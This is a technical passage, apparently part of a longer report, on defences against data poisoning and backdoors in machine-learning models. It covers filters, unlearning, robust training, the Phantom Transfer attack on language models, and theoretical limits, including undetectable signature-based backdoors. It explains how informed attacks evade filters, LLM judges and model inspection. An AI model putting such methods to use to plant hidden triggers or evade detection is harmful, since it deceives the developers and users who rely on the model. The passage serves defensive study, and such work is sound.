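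Article 15 does not require a proof that poisoning cannot change a system's output. It sets no poisoning budget that a system must withstand and no minimum certified accuracy. The law firm Lewis Silkin observes that the Act does little to indicate which measures would be "appropriate". Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, suggests evidence such as robustness test reports, penetration tests and vulnerability scans in its compliance guide, *Article 15*. A developer could offer a certificate as additional evidence, but an empirical defence with good test results might satisfy the article without one.

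## Tests of data filtering, clean-up and robust training

Most of the defences a developer could offer under Article 15 are empirical, meaning that the only evidence for them is that they withstood the attacks used in tests. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) groups them by when they act. Filters remove suspicious examples before training, robust training changes the training procedure, and model repair tries to clean a model that has already learned from the poison. Each approach assumes something about the poison, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

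### Filters and the assumption that poison looks unusual

Poison that closely resembles clean data should have little effect on the model, so effective poison should look different, as Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explain in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. A filter therefore scores every training example by how unusual it is and discards the highest-scoring ones, for example the top 5% of each class. The score may be the example's distance from the average of its class or from its nearest neighbours, or its loss under a model trained on all the data.

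Filters for neural networks usually score the internal features g(x) instead of the raw input. Deep k-NN looks for examples whose label differs from those of their nearest neighbours in feature space. Activation clustering sorts the examples of a class into groups with similar features and treats a group that stands apart as suspect. The spectral signatures method finds the direction v in which the features of a class vary most, and gives each example the score

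(v · (g(x) − μ))²

where μ is the average of the class's features. Suppose 5% of a class is poisoned and the poison's features lie, on average, 10 units from those of the clean examples. Each group has a variance of 1 around its own average. The gap between the groups adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75 to the variance in that direction, for a total of 5.75. If the features vary less than this in every other direction, v points towards the poison and the poisoned examples get the highest scores. But if clean images vary more in some other direction, say with a variance of 6 between light and dark backgrounds, the method ranks the examples by background and keeps most of the poison.

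Koh and colleagues tested five filters on linear classifiers. The filters stopped all the existing attacks they tried, so testing only those attacks would have made the defence look effective. They then designed three attacks that took the filters into account. With only 3% poisoned data added, these attacks raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Discarding 5% of the data would be enough to remove all of this poison, so the filters failed because they chose the wrong examples.

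The informed attacks worked because the attacker could plan the poisoned examples together. Anomaly detectors suit faults that arise independently, such as a broken sensor, whereas coordinated examples can each look normal. The poisoned examples did not need a high loss either, so discarding the examples that the model fit worst did not stop the attacks. The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test set and the defender's procedure, which few real attackers would know. The filters were also automatic, and Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a human expert might have recognised some of the poisoned examples.

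Defences that assume poisoned data looks unusual can fail in malware detection. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) used poisoned files that were valid programs and resembled ordinary ones in the features that detectors use. It tested filters that removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, along with other kinds of defence. Some defences helped particular detectors, but none consistently eliminated the attack, and the paper reports average attack success rates between 82% and 87%.

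### Clean-up and the assumption that poison can be removed

A developer who discovers poison after training might prefer to repair the model, since retraining may be very expensive. One approach, pruning, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean examples, on the assumption that a backdoor uses its own neurons. Pruning can also remove neurons the model needs, so developers often follow it with fine-tuning on clean data. Geiping and colleagues point out that this works only with a lot of trustworthy data, and that an attacker can design poison that activates the same neurons as clean data.

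Machine unlearning aims to turn a trained model into the one that training without certain examples would have produced. It was developed mainly to protect the privacy of people who ask a company to delete their data. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and on the small language model GPT-2, fine-tuned to judge film reviews.

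Further training on the clean examples restored most of the lost overall accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned images out of 50,000, the image classifier's accuracy was 69.6%. Ten more passes through the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a model trained from scratch without the poison. Gradient ascent, which is meant to reverse the training steps that involved the poison, reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

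Targeted poison was harder to remove. Further training usually left its effect in place even when the model's general accuracy was good, and no method removed every kind of poison from both models. A method could work on one model and fail on the other. The usual test of unlearning checks whether a model's loss on an example is low enough to suggest that the model trained on it. Most of the methods passed this test, so it would have missed many of these failures. For a more sensitive test, Pawelczyk and colleagues added known random noise to some training images and looked for traces of it in the finished model. They found traces after every method.

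They propose two explanations. Poison moves the parameters further than ordinary examples do, so removing its effect takes more steps than the budget allows. It may also move them in directions that clean data does not affect. A model with two parameters shows how this can happen. Suppose it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and poisoning has set w₂ to 5. The gradient of the squared error with respect to w₂ is

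2x₂(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − y)

which is 0 for every clean example, because x₂ is 0. Fine-tuning on clean data can therefore continue indefinitely without changing w₂, unless the training also shrinks unused parameters. In a real network, clean and poisoned inputs share most parameters, so the separation is less complete. Pawelczyk and colleagues checked both explanations only on linear and logistic regression.

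A real defender would rarely have a complete list of the poisoned examples. Even retraining from scratch can fail if some are missed, because they plant the backdoor again. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) introduced an unlearning method for this situation. It removed more of the poison's effect than an earlier method and reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the earlier method. *MUBox* (2025) found that unlearning results varied greatly with the type of poisoning, and that one method preserved a model's accuracy after 2,500 flipped labels but not after 5,000.

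### Training against simulated attacks

Robust training leaves the poison in the dataset, or at least does not require the developer to identify it beforehand, and tries to weaken its effect. Adversarial training is the best-known form. Its original purpose was to protect a model from test-time attacks. Instead of minimising the loss on the training examples as they are, it minimises the loss on the worst nearby versions of them:

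choose θ to minimise the average of max L(f(x + Δ, θ), y), over every change Δ of at most ε per pixel

At each step, the training program searches for a small change to each image that makes the current model misclassify it, then trains the model to classify the changed image correctly. This may also help against poison that consists of small changes to images, because the model learns to ignore changes of that size.

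Adversarial training can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Geiping and colleagues tested it against the Bullseye Polytope attack, with the victim retraining only the last layer of a network. Over 20 trials, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 5%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 92.0% to 77.8%. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), which studied poison meant to lower a model's overall accuracy, reports that adversarial training reduced accuracy on a larger network from 76.1% to 47.9%. Adversarial training helped more than the other defences tested in that paper, but none restored the accuracy of a model trained on clean data.

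There is less reason to expect adversarial training to protect against a visible trigger, because such a trigger is not a small change to every pixel. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that protection depends on which changes the model trains on. Training on spatially distorted images, for example, gave notable protection against common backdoors that use a patch. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites five studies for the general observation that models made robust to some test-time attacks may even become more vulnerable to backdoors.

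Geiping and colleagues adapted the idea to poisoning. Their training program repeats the following steps for each batch:

1. Divide the batch at random into stand-in poison and stand-in targets.
2. Run a known poisoning attack on the stand-in poison, so that training on it would make the current model misclassify the targets.
3. Train the model on the whole batch with its original labels, including the correct labels of the targets.

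The defence reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 0%, and that of MetaPoison from 70% to 10%. Training against gradient matching also protected against attacks not used in the training, reducing the hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate from 56% to 3%. When the victim retrained only the last layer, the defence lowered accuracy by about three percentage points and made training take five times as long.

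Protection against one trigger did not always extend to another. In another test, the attacker put a small patch, either a noisy checkerboard or a company logo, on 5% of the training images. Training with patches of random noise lowered the checkerboard's success rate from 70% to 30%, but lowered the logo's only from 80% to 66%. Training with patches cut from other images lowered both to about 26%. A defender who did not know the trigger could not have known which patches to use.

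The terms "robust training" and "certified training" can be misleading. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) notes that they often refer to methods that calculate bounds on a model's outputs during training so that researchers can later prove more about its behaviour on altered test inputs. These methods give no guarantee about altered training data.

### Limiting each example's pull

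The bad label in the one-parameter model from the first section did so much damage because its gradient was 24, while the clean example's was −2. Gradient clipping sets a maximum length C for each example's gradient g and shortens any that exceeds it:

clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

With C = 2, the two gradients become −2 and 2. Their average is 0, so the parameter stays at 1 instead of moving to −0.1. Clipping also slows learning from clean data. The two clean gradients, −2 and −8, both become −2, and the parameter moves to 1.2 instead of 1.5.

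Clipping limits each example's effect on the update, but several poisoned examples can still outweigh the clean ones together. If a batch contains one clean example and three poisoned copies, the clipped gradients average (−2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1, and the parameter moves away from the right answer. Clipping also does little against poisoned examples whose gradients are no larger than those of clean examples.

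In the usual version of this defence, the training program adds random noise to the clipped gradients, which hides the contribution of any one example and can support a privacy guarantee. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) separated clipping from adding noise. Without noise, a low clipping limit significantly reduced the success of attacks that used a single poisoned example. Adding noise made the models less accurate. Koh and colleagues found that another way of limiting an example's influence, a stronger penalty on large weights, could make linear models easier to poison.

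### Dropping isolated examples

A filter that runs during training can use information that is not available beforehand. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) first tried different combinations from a set of 500 poisoned images to find which ones made an attack succeed. When the victim trained a network from scratch, about 8% of the images were enough for the gradient matching attack to work, and removing them stopped it. When the victim retrained only the last layer, about 90% of the images in the Bullseye Polytope attack contributed.

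To affect the target, an effective poisoned image needs a gradient close to the target's. Its gradient therefore moves away from those of its own class early in training. The effective images also start from different photographs and change in different ways, so each one tends to end up alone. The researchers' defence, EPIC, looks for such loners:

1. Train normally for a warm-up period.
2. In each class, choose a set of representative examples whose gradients together lie as close as possible to those of the whole class.
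3. Assign every example to the representative with the most similar gradient.
4. Drop each representative to which no other example was assigned.
5. Continue training, and repeat from step 2 every few passes through the data.

On 100 datasets poisoned by gradient matching, EPIC reduced the attack's success rate from 45% to 1%, but accuracy also fell from 95.0% to 90.3%. Against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack with no visible trigger in the training data, the success rate fell from 79% to 12% and accuracy from 94.4% to 88.3%. EPIC reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy in tests where the victim retrained the last layer. EPIC takes less time than training against simulated attacks. The paper describes the extra time as almost zero, but in its measurements one version took 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 18 minutes without a defence.

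The paper also proves that, under a condition on the shape of the loss, dropping the isolated examples only slightly changes how the training loss progresses. This theorem gives no guarantee against the worst attack, and it would hold even if the attack succeeded, because a model with a backdoor can fit its training data very well.

An attacker who knows how EPIC works would want the effective poison to form groups instead of standing alone. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman argue that arranging this would take a lot of resources and might weaken the attack. They leave one possible method to future work, and their main experiments do not include an attack designed against EPIC.

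### The same defences against different attacks

The table combines two sets of tests on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the attack's success rate, then the model's accuracy on ordinary images, both in percent. The gradient matching results come from Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman's shorter training runs, and the rest come from Geiping and colleagues. A dash marks a combination missing from the comparison.

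| Defence | Gradient matching, trained from scratch | Bullseye Polytope, last layer retrained | Logo backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 / 92.5 | 100 / 92.0 | 80 / 91.7 |
| Deep k-NN | 21 / 91.9 | 75 / 91.9 | 77 / 91.0 |
| Spectral signatures | 17 / 90.1 | 0 / 92.1 | 84 / 77.4 |
| Activation clustering | 9 / 84.2 | 0 / 91.3 | 87 / 80.4 |
| Adversarial training | – | 5 / 77.8 | – |
| Training against simulated attacks | 0 / 88.0 | 10 / 88.6 | 26 / 91.2 |
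| Gradient clipping with noise | 2 / 70.3 | 85 / 69.8 | 94 / 69.2 |
| Dropping isolated examples | 2.7 / 90.9 | – | – |

Spectral signatures and activation clustering stopped Bullseye Polytope completely but had no effect on the logo backdoor, even though Geiping and colleagues gave the filters the exact number of poisoned images. Clipping with noise showed the opposite pattern to these filters on gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope, almost eliminating the first while barely affecting the second. Results for only one attack would therefore give the wrong impression of several defences.

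The low success rates are also uncertain, because Geiping and colleagues ran only 20 trials for each targeted attack. An attack with a true success rate of 14% would still fail in all 20 trials about 5% of the time, so a measured rate of 0% does not rule out a true rate of 10%.

### Phantom Transfer

The hardest recent test of filters is *Phantom Transfer* (2026), in which Draganov, Dur and colleagues poisoned a fine-tuning dataset so that language models trained on it favoured a chosen subject: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The dataset consisted of short, ordinary answers to everyday requests, with no recognisable reference to the subject. The team measured success by asking each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country and counting how often it named the subject.

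The 11 measures tried on the data included a control that removed 10% of the examples at random, checks for unusual word frequencies, filters based on numerical representations of the text, and language models acting as judges. Some of the defences were stronger than any real defender could expect. One judge received a full description of the attack and its target. Another defence used a different language model to rewrite every answer in the dataset.

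These defences worked well when the poison was recognisable. The word check and the judge each caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset, and the informed judge did the same for four attacks that were more conspicuous or better understood. But the informed judge found only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples in Phantom Transfer. A judge that knew nothing about the attack flagged at most 1.2% of them, compared with 7.8% of the examples in a clean dataset.

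The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-4.1 mini named the chosen subject after training on the filtered data. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Judge told about the attack | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| Every answer rewritten | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |

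Two of the reductions from the strongest defences were large, although Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. Rewriting the answers reduced the rate for Reagan by more than two thirds, and a classifier trained on examples of the poison stopped the attack for Stalin. With 50 questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. More importantly, no defence stopped the attack for all four subjects.

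Unlike most of the language-model backdoors in earlier sections, this attack's strength depended on the poisoned share of the data instead of the number of poisoned examples. In the main experiments, every example in the dataset was poisoned. The method would therefore suit an attacker who supplies a whole dataset, but not one who can only slip in 250 documents. The planted preference was also harmless, and the team did not test whether human reviewers would notice anything odd.

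Checks on the finished model initially did better than filters. When the researchers questioned poisoned models directly about their preferences, a judge reported a problem in every evaluation of the standard attack, compared with 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned model. The researchers then made the preference appear only after a trigger. Direct questioning was much less reliable against this version, which also survived the informed judge and the rewriting.

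### From passed tests to the worst case

Suppose a defence has stopped every attack in a long series of tests, A to K. Someone who concludes that it can withstand poisoning in general has to deal with the following argument:

1. The defence stopped attacks A to K.
2. Within the budget, the attacker may choose any dataset in T(D), the collection of permitted poisoned datasets.
3. Attacks A to K produced only a few of these datasets, and nothing shows that the rest would do no more harm.
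4. The tests therefore set no upper limit on the harm that poisoning could do.

Saying that a defence "stopped" an attack often overstates the test results, because the word usually refers to an average success rate. Against EPIC, for example, gradient matching had a 1% success rate over 100 datasets, which means that one attack still worked. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise the standard practice of reporting average success over randomly chosen targets. An attacker may care about one particular input, and some inputs are much easier to attack than others. Xu and colleagues propose measures, calculated from a clean model, that predict which inputs are easiest and hardest to poison, so that testers can examine the extremes and defenders can protect the most vulnerable cases.

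One objection to the second premise is that real attackers cannot search all of T(D). They may not know the clean data, the defence or the type of model, and even Koh and colleagues had to use approximations because the exact search was too hard. This is a reason to expect many attackers to fall short of the worst case, but it doesn't show by how much, and a defender who relies on it is relying partly on secrecy.

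The third premise would be false if the tested datasets were representative in the right way, but random sampling does not make them so. An attacker who may flip ten labels out of 1,000 can choose from about 2.6 × 10²³ datasets. If a tester tries 1,000 of them at random and none does harm, the tester can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of all the datasets are harmful. That still allows about 8 × 10²⁰ harmful datasets, and the attacker needs only one. Sampling therefore estimates how common harmful datasets are without showing whether an attacker can find one.

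Tests with adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of the defence, are much better evidence because they search for the cases most likely to break it. But an adaptive attack can still fail because it was badly designed. When Geiping and colleagues built their defence's random changes into the optimisation of the poison, the attack became weaker, because the changes hid the information needed to improve the poison. That attack alone would have made their defence look better than it was. They obtained a stronger test by giving the attacker a model trained with the same defence.

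Only a certificate would prevent this conclusion, because a certificate covers every dataset in T(D). The four steps do not imply that the defence is weak. A defence that has passed many tests could be secure against all poisoning within the budget, but the tests cannot establish whether it is.

### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

Defenders of empirical methods can accept this argument and reply that few security measures withstand every possible attack, and that a filter is useful if it forces an attacker to work harder. All the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried failed against basic filters, so a website that used such a filter would have been safe from anyone who only copied those attacks.

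Evading a defence can also weaken the attack. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for models that learn from images with captions. When the researchers altered poisoned images to get past the filter, the success rates of two attacks fell below 10% even on models with no defence. However, the researchers were testing their own filter, and someone with more time might find a disguise that weakens the attack less.

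When one defence fails, another can still catch the attack. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tested a filter for models that summarise text and a separate check on the finished model. An informed attack reduced the share of poisoned examples that the filter caught from 90.4% to 73.8%, but the check still flagged every poisoned model. The models' average score was 8.1, only slightly above the 7.5 at which the check flags a model, so an attack aimed at both defences would not have to lower the score by much.

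Empirical defences can also be applied at a larger scale than certified ones. Draganov and colleagues ran their filters on 52,000 training examples for large commercial models, while Lorenz and colleagues describe a certificate from earlier work that covered a model trained on 100 handwritten digits. Today, empirical defences are the only ones available to a company with a large language model for most of its training.

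Making an attack harder may deter a vandal, but someone with a strong financial motive may still make the effort, and once one attacker invents a way to evade a defence, others can copy it. The defences also cause errors on ordinary cases, whether or not anyone attacks. In the longer runs against gradient matching, the mildest version of EPIC lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 92.5%, or about 245 extra errors in every 10,000 cases. Gradient clipping with noise lowered it to 80.7%, or about 1,420 extra errors. Both reduced the attack's success rate to around 2%, but a hospital that chose clipping would be accepting hundreds of additional mistakes to prevent an attack that might never happen.

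## What theory says about the limits of any defence

Some theorems set a limit on how well any defence can do. Most of them assume an attacker who can make the training data look exactly as it would if the truth were different. Because the learner sees the same data in both cases, an answer that is right in one is wrong in the other.

### How much corruption any learner can withstand

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a model called malicious noise. Each training example is clean with probability 1 − η. With probability η, an attacker supplies any example at all, knowing the correct rule, how the inputs are distributed and the current state of the learner's calculation. No learner can guarantee an error below ε once

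η ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For an error of 5%, the limit on the corrupted share of the data is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. Equivalently, corrupting a share η of the data can force an error of η/(1 − η), which is 11% when a tenth of the data is corrupt and 25% when a fifth is.

A small example contains most of the proof. Suppose 5% of a hospital's scans show a certain kind of nodule, and nothing else in the data indicates whether it is dangerous. Among 2,000 clean scans, 100 show the nodule and are labelled "dangerous". An attacker adds 100 more labelled "harmless", which make up 4.8% of the new total of 2,100. If the nodule were harmless, an attacker could produce the same dataset by adding 100 scans labelled "dangerous" to 100 correctly labelled ones. The learner sees 100 scans with each label in both situations, so either answer is wrong for 5% of patients in one of them. Collecting two million scans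 would not help, because both counts would grow in proportion. More data does help when the mislabelling is random, as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) points out.

The theorem holds even if the learner has unlimited data and computing power, and it applies to almost any set of rules worth learning. But it requires the learner to succeed on every distribution of inputs, so a particular dataset may be much safer than the limit suggests. Learning also takes more data as the corrupted share approaches the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, if the share is below the limit by a small gap Δ, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to ε/Δ². Halving the gap then requires about four times as much data.

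Kearns and Li wrote that their results also hold for learners that answer at random, but the nodule example shows that this limit does not hold for them. A learner that called the nodule dangerous half the time would be wrong for 2.5% of patients in either situation, instead of 5% in one of them. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that a learner allowed to answer at random can always get down to about half the old limit with a reasonable amount of data, and earlier work had shown that no learner can do better. Instead of giving a random diagnosis, the learner can report a 50% probability that the nodule is dangerous, so a doctor can see that the data does not settle the question.

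Malicious noise corrupts examples selected at random. An attacker who can choose which examples to corrupt does more damage. If 10% of the scans showed the nodule, relabelling half of them would corrupt only 5% of the data but leave the labels evenly split for 10% of patients. The table uses formulas that Blanc proves or cites to give the lowest worst-case error, in percent, that a learner can guarantee when 5% of the data is corrupt.

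| What the attacker may do | Learner always gives the same answer to an input | Learner may answer at random |
|---|---|---|
| Supply any example, at random points in the data | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Choose which examples to change, and change them in any way | 10 | 7.5 |
| The same, but the learner knows how clean inputs are distributed | 10 | 5 |
| Choose which labels to change | 10 | 5 |

Trustworthy unlabelled data can therefore improve a learner's guarantees, even when an attacker controls some of the labelled data. The higher figures in the middle column also depend on a single input, such as the nodule, occurring often. Blanc shows that when no input is common, a learner that always gives the same answer can do about as well as one that answers at random.

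All these limits concern average error, and they are reassuring when the poisoned share is tiny. At 0.00016%, the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model, the malicious-noise limit would be practically zero. Their backdoor still worked, which is consistent with that limit because an attack on a few chosen inputs hardly affects average error.

### Attacks on one known case

A loan applicant who could tamper with a bank's training data would care only about the decision on their own application. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) studies this kind of attacker, who knows the test input in advance and may replace b of the m training examples. The learner does not know which input is the target.

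The guarantees depend on how the number of examples an attacker can replace, b, grows with the size of the training set, m. If b grows more slowly than m, say as its square root, the attacker can replace 100 examples out of 10,000 but only 1,000 out of a million. Any set of rules that is learnable from clean data then remains learnable, and the learner can certify individual predictions. If b is a fixed share of m, there is no such general guarantee, and for some linear classifiers the attacker can push the expected error towards 100%. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, models with high ordinary accuracy, such as convolutional networks, were often easier to attack than simpler ones. The researchers suggest that models which memorise their data may be more exposed.

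Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, worked out how bad a fixed share is. They measured the probability that a random test case is one on which the attacker could cause an error by replacing a share η of the training data. When some rule in the set is perfectly correct, the best achievable value is proportional to

d · η

where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the set of rules can label in every possible combination. A rule of the form "dangerous if larger than t" has a VC dimension of 1, because no choice of t can call a small nodule dangerous and a larger one harmless. Richer sets of rules have higher values.

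The factor d appears because the attacker can choose which records to alter after seeing the test case. Suppose 50 rare diseases each account for 0.1% of a hospital's records, and learning about one doesn't help with another. An attacker who can alter 0.1% of the records can relabel every example of any one disease. An attacker who wants to lower average accuracy has to pick one disease in advance, which affects 0.1% of patients. A targeted attacker picks after learning which patient is coming, so patients with any of the 50 diseases, 5% of the total, are at risk.

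The theorem shows how the risk scales but not its exact size, because the constants in Hanneke and colleagues' upper and lower bounds are far apart. Large neural networks have very high VC dimensions, so some distribution of data would make them vulnerable to a tiny poisoned share. The theorem does not establish whether medical or financial data resembles that distribution. It also assumes that a perfect rule exists. Without one, there is data on which an attacker can push any deterministic learner to at least twice the error of the best available rule.

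### The lethal dose conjecture

VC dimension describes a whole set of rules, but some cases are easier to learn than others. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit for each case separately. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which any learner could reliably classify a given input. The conjecture is that, with a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more than roughly

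N / n

poisoned examples on that input, up to a constant factor. Beyond this, an attacker who knows how the clean data is distributed, and can both add and remove examples, can reduce the learner to guessing.

Suppose the input has different correct labels in two possible worlds, and the training data from those worlds differs in about one example per thousand. A learner needs on the order of 1,000 clean examples before it is likely to see any difference between the worlds. An attacker can make one world's data look like the other's by changing about one example per thousand, or 1,000 in a training set of a million. The number of clean examples needed, n, and the dose are therefore each about 1,000, and their product is about N, the size of the training set. The rate at which the two worlds' data differs determines both how many clean examples the learner needs and how few examples the attacker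 has to change.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture in three simplified settings. In one, the inputs fall into perfect groups and the learner only has to learn each group's label. In another, the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so the learner must memorise each one. In the third, the classes form round clouds of points, all of the same width. No one has proved the conjecture for neural networks trained on real images or text. If it holds, some voting methods already come within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

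If a rare disease appears in 50 of a million records and nothing else in the data helps to diagnose it, a learner needs about 20,000 records to encounter it once. The tolerable dose is then around 50 poisoned records, about as many as there are genuine records of the disease. Under the same attack, a model may be safe on a common disease but have no protection on this one. Collecting ten million records from the same population would raise the dose to about 500, but a defence can tolerate a larger *share* of poison only if it learns the disease from fewer examples. Rarity matters less if the disease resembles common ones, because the learner can then use what it has learned from them.

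The conjecture limits the best possible defence. Ordinary training may fail at a much smaller dose, so the conjecture does not conflict with the near-constant number of documents that Souly and colleagues found. The doses for separate cases also cannot be added up to predict general damage. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that this would overestimate the power of an attacker who wants to harm many cases at once, since the same poisoned examples may not work against all of them.

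### Why detection has limits too

These theorems also apply to filtering, because a filter followed by training is itself a learner. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data, a developer cannot even determine whether a dataset contains a backdoor.

A detector that examines only the training data cannot always tell a poisoned dataset from an honest one. In a collection of chest X-rays, for example, 1% of the images might have a small metal marker in the corner, and all of those might be labelled "pneumonia". The marker may come from a portable scanner that staff use for patients too ill to leave their beds, in which case it is a real clue. Or an attacker may have stamped it on healthy patients' images and changed the labels. If nothing else in the images shows which happened, the two datasets can be identical. The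 detector must then give the same result for both, so it will either miss the attack or reject honest data.

A detector can work if it has further information, such as records of where each image came from, or if it relies on an assumption about how backdoors differ from natural features. Many existing filters, including spectral signatures, rely on an unstated assumption of this kind. Khaddaj and colleagues explicitly assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They prove that their detector works under a formal version of this assumption, but the proof does not cover attacks that use a weaker trigger.

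Inspecting the finished model has limits of a different kind. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who pays an untrustworthy company to train a classifier. One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check:

1. The company trains an ordinary classifier.
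2. It adds a component that checks whether part of the input contains a valid signature for the rest, and changes the answer if so.
3. To use the backdoor, the company makes small changes to an input so that it contains a valid signature.

A customer who can only submit inputs and read the answers has no practical way to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, because that would amount to forging a digital signature. The proof assumes that such forgery is infeasible. Nobody has proved this, although much of internet security depends on it. A customer who could read the model's code might notice the added component.

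Another construction hides the backdoor even from inspectors who have all the parameters and the training data, but only in certain simple networks. In one such type, the first layer consists of random numbers that training leaves unchanged, and the company draws these numbers from a distribution that looks normal but contains a secret pattern. No efficient test can then tell whether the backdoor is there, provided that a problem related to those used in modern encryption is as hard as cryptographers believe.

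The theorems rule out a universal test that could certify any model from an untrusted supplier as free of backdoors. In both constructions, however, the attacker controls the training process and the training data can be clean, so the theorems do not show that someone who only plants web pages could create an undetectable backdoor. They also leave open whether a developer could disable a backdoor without finding it.

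### What can be proved for simple learners

Positive results avoid these limits by assuming more. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied linear classifiers trained after a filter has removed outliers. The attacker may add ηn examples to n clean ones. Since anything the filter rejects has no effect, only examples that pass it matter, and the worst-case loss is approximately at most

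the minimum over θ of [ average clean loss + η · (largest loss of any example that passes the filter) ]

If a model has an average loss of 0.04 on clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on any example that passes the filter, then adding 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones gives a bound of 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.10. To find a good θ, the algorithm repeatedly finds the permitted example with the highest loss under the current model and adjusts the model to reduce the bound. These examples together form an attack, so the calculation gives a lower estimate of the possible damage as well as an upper one.

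With poison making up 23% of the combined data, the method certified an error of at most 7% in telling handwritten ones from sevens, and at most 10% in telling dogs from fish. No attack the team tried raised the error above 4%. Kearns and Li's formula gives a worst-case error of 30% for the same share of poison. The results are compatible because Kearns and Li require the learner to work on every distribution, while this certificate is for two datasets with well-separated classes and a filter that knows the true centre of each class. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the same kind of filter. The reviews contained almost 90,000 different words, many of them irrelevant to the verdict, which gave the attacker plenty of room to stay within the filter's limits.

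In practice, a filter has to estimate the centres from data that may include the poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues tested this version, 5% of poison still did little harm on the two image datasets, but 30% raised the error on the digits to 40%. The poisoned examples had moved the estimated centres, so the filter accepted points it should have rejected. The certificate also assumes that the model performs about as well on new cases as on the clean training data, and that the filter removes no important clean examples. Calculating it requires the clean data, so it is more useful for designing a defence than for protecting a dataset that may already be corrupt. The bound does not extend to training a whole neural network, because an attacker might steer the training into a bad solution that small steps cannot escape.

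One theorem does cover a small neural network. Karmakar, Mukherjee and Muthukumar (2020), in *Guarantees on Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks Under a Data Poisoning Attack*, considered networks with two layers in which every unit applies the same adjustable filter, a list of weights w, to a different part of the input. The network predicts a number, and the correct answers come from a network of the same design with unknown weights w\*. An attacker may shift any answer by up to θ but may not alter the inputs. The proof applies to a special training algorithm, which resembles gradient descent but leaves out part of the gradient. With probability at least 1 − δ, it ends with weights within a distance of about

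θ / √(δc)

of w\*, where c depends on the network, the inputs and how often the attacker acts. If c is 1 and the permitted chance of failure is 5%, this distance is about 4.5θ.

The guarantee requires c to be positive, which can be a strict condition. For a single unit with 100 independent inputs, each following a standard bell curve, c is positive under Karmakar and colleagues' formula only if the attacker changes fewer than about one answer in ten. The proof also assumes that each set of inputs is as likely as the same set with every sign reversed. It does not cover classification, ordinary gradient descent or deeper networks.

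Both positive theorems limit what the attacker may change and assume something about the data or the model. The impossibility results show why a useful guarantee needs such conditions. If the attacker's budget is large enough to make two different truths produce the same training set, and nothing else distinguishes them, no defence can recover the right answer, however much computing power it uses. No defence can therefore provide what a supplier promises when it guarantees protection against data poisoning without stating a budget or any assumption about the data.

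## Randomised smoothing: what its theorem covers

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee with a stated budget and needs almost no assumptions about the data or the model. It replaces a single prediction with the most common prediction over many random variations. The name refers to two methods. Input smoothing adds noise to a trained model's input, and its guarantee covers changes to that input. Training-set smoothing trains a new model on each of many random versions of the training data, and its guarantee covers changes to that data. The two methods share their mathematics, so it is easy to mistake a guarantee about inputs for one about poisoning.

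### Noise on the input of a fixed model

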